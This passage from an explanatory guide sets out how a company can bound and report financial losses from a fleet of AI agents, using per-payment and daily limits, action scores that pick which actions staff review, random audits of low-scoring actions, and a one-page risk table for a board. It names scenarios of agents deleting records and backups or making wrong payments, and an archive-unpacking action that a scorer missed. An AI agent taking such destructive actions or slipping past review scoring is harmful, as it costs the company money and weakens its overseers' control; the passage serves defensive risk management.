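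Limits also make a fleet easier to model. If no severe failure in the earlier fleet can cost more than $5 million, value at risk at 99.9% is $5.5 million for any tail index between 1 and 2. Without the limit, it ranges from $7.6 million to $50.5 million. With the limit, the company doesn't need to know where in that range the index falls, which it can't determine from its data.

A limit contains losses only if it covers everything that one cause can do. An agent with a limit of $5,000 per payment can still lose $5 million in 1,000 payments, so the company also needs daily limits for each agent and for the whole fleet. Limits also create work, since someone must handle the legitimate payments that exceed them. For data, the equivalent of a small transaction is narrow access, such as access to one client's file instead of the whole database.

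### Using action scores to choose what to review

People can't approve every action, but per-action scores are still useful for choosing which ones to review. Suppose the company's staff can review 1,000 of the fleet's 10 million actions a year, and 100 of those 10 million are deletions of infrastructure. If the 1,000 highest-scoring actions include all the deletions, staff can check every deletion. A random sample of 1,000 actions a year would include, on average, about one deletion every 100 years.

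The score only needs to put the right actions near the top, so compression and arbitrary numbering do little harm here. It can still miss actions that look harmless, such as unpacking the archive in the DataTalks.Club case. Staff should therefore also review a random sample of low-scoring actions. If they find no problems in 300, the rule of three puts the rate of such problems below 1%. That bound is far too loose for catastrophes, but a sample of this size is enough to reveal a scorer that often misses problems.

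### A one-page report

A decision-maker needs the expected loss, the chance of larger losses, the scenarios and shared causes behind them, and the assumptions that could change the result. The page below gives these for the earlier fleet, using invented scenarios. Its ranges come from the optimistic and pessimistic cases above.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Direct financial loss to the company in 2027 from 100 agents taking 10 million actions |
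| Expected loss | $650,000 (range $540,000 to $1.1 million) |
| Chance of losing more than $1 million | 4.9% (2% to 10%) |
| Chance of losing more than $5 million | 0.5% (0.1% to 1.7%) |
| Chance of losing more than $10 million | 0.17% (0.02% to 0.7%) |
| Chance of losing more than $50 million | 0.014% (0.001% to 0.09%) |
| Named scenarios | Stolen credential, once in 50 years; wrong payments after a faulty update, once in 50 years; deleted records and backups, once in 100 years |
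| Shared causes | All agents run one model and update on the same day; 40 share a credential |
| Assumptions | Small errors come from the log; the rate, minimum size and tail index of severe failures are judgements |
| Limits of the estimate | Leaves out harm to clients that money can't repair, and any scenario not named |

The four chances are points on the curve of loss against probability. The full page should show this curve as a graph, with its range. The frequencies of the three scenarios add up to one severe failure in 20 years, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the total.

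Suppose the company has $10 million in reserves and its board accepts at most a 0.1% yearly chance of losing more. The central estimate of 0.17% is too high, and the range includes values above and below the board's limit, so refining the model is unlikely to show whether the risk is acceptable. If payment limits and protected backups kept every severe failure below $5 million, the chance of losing more than the reserves would fall below 0.02% even in the pessimistic case. The board could then approve the fleet on the condition that those safeguards stay in place, and ask for a new page whenever the model, the number of actions or the agents' permissions change.
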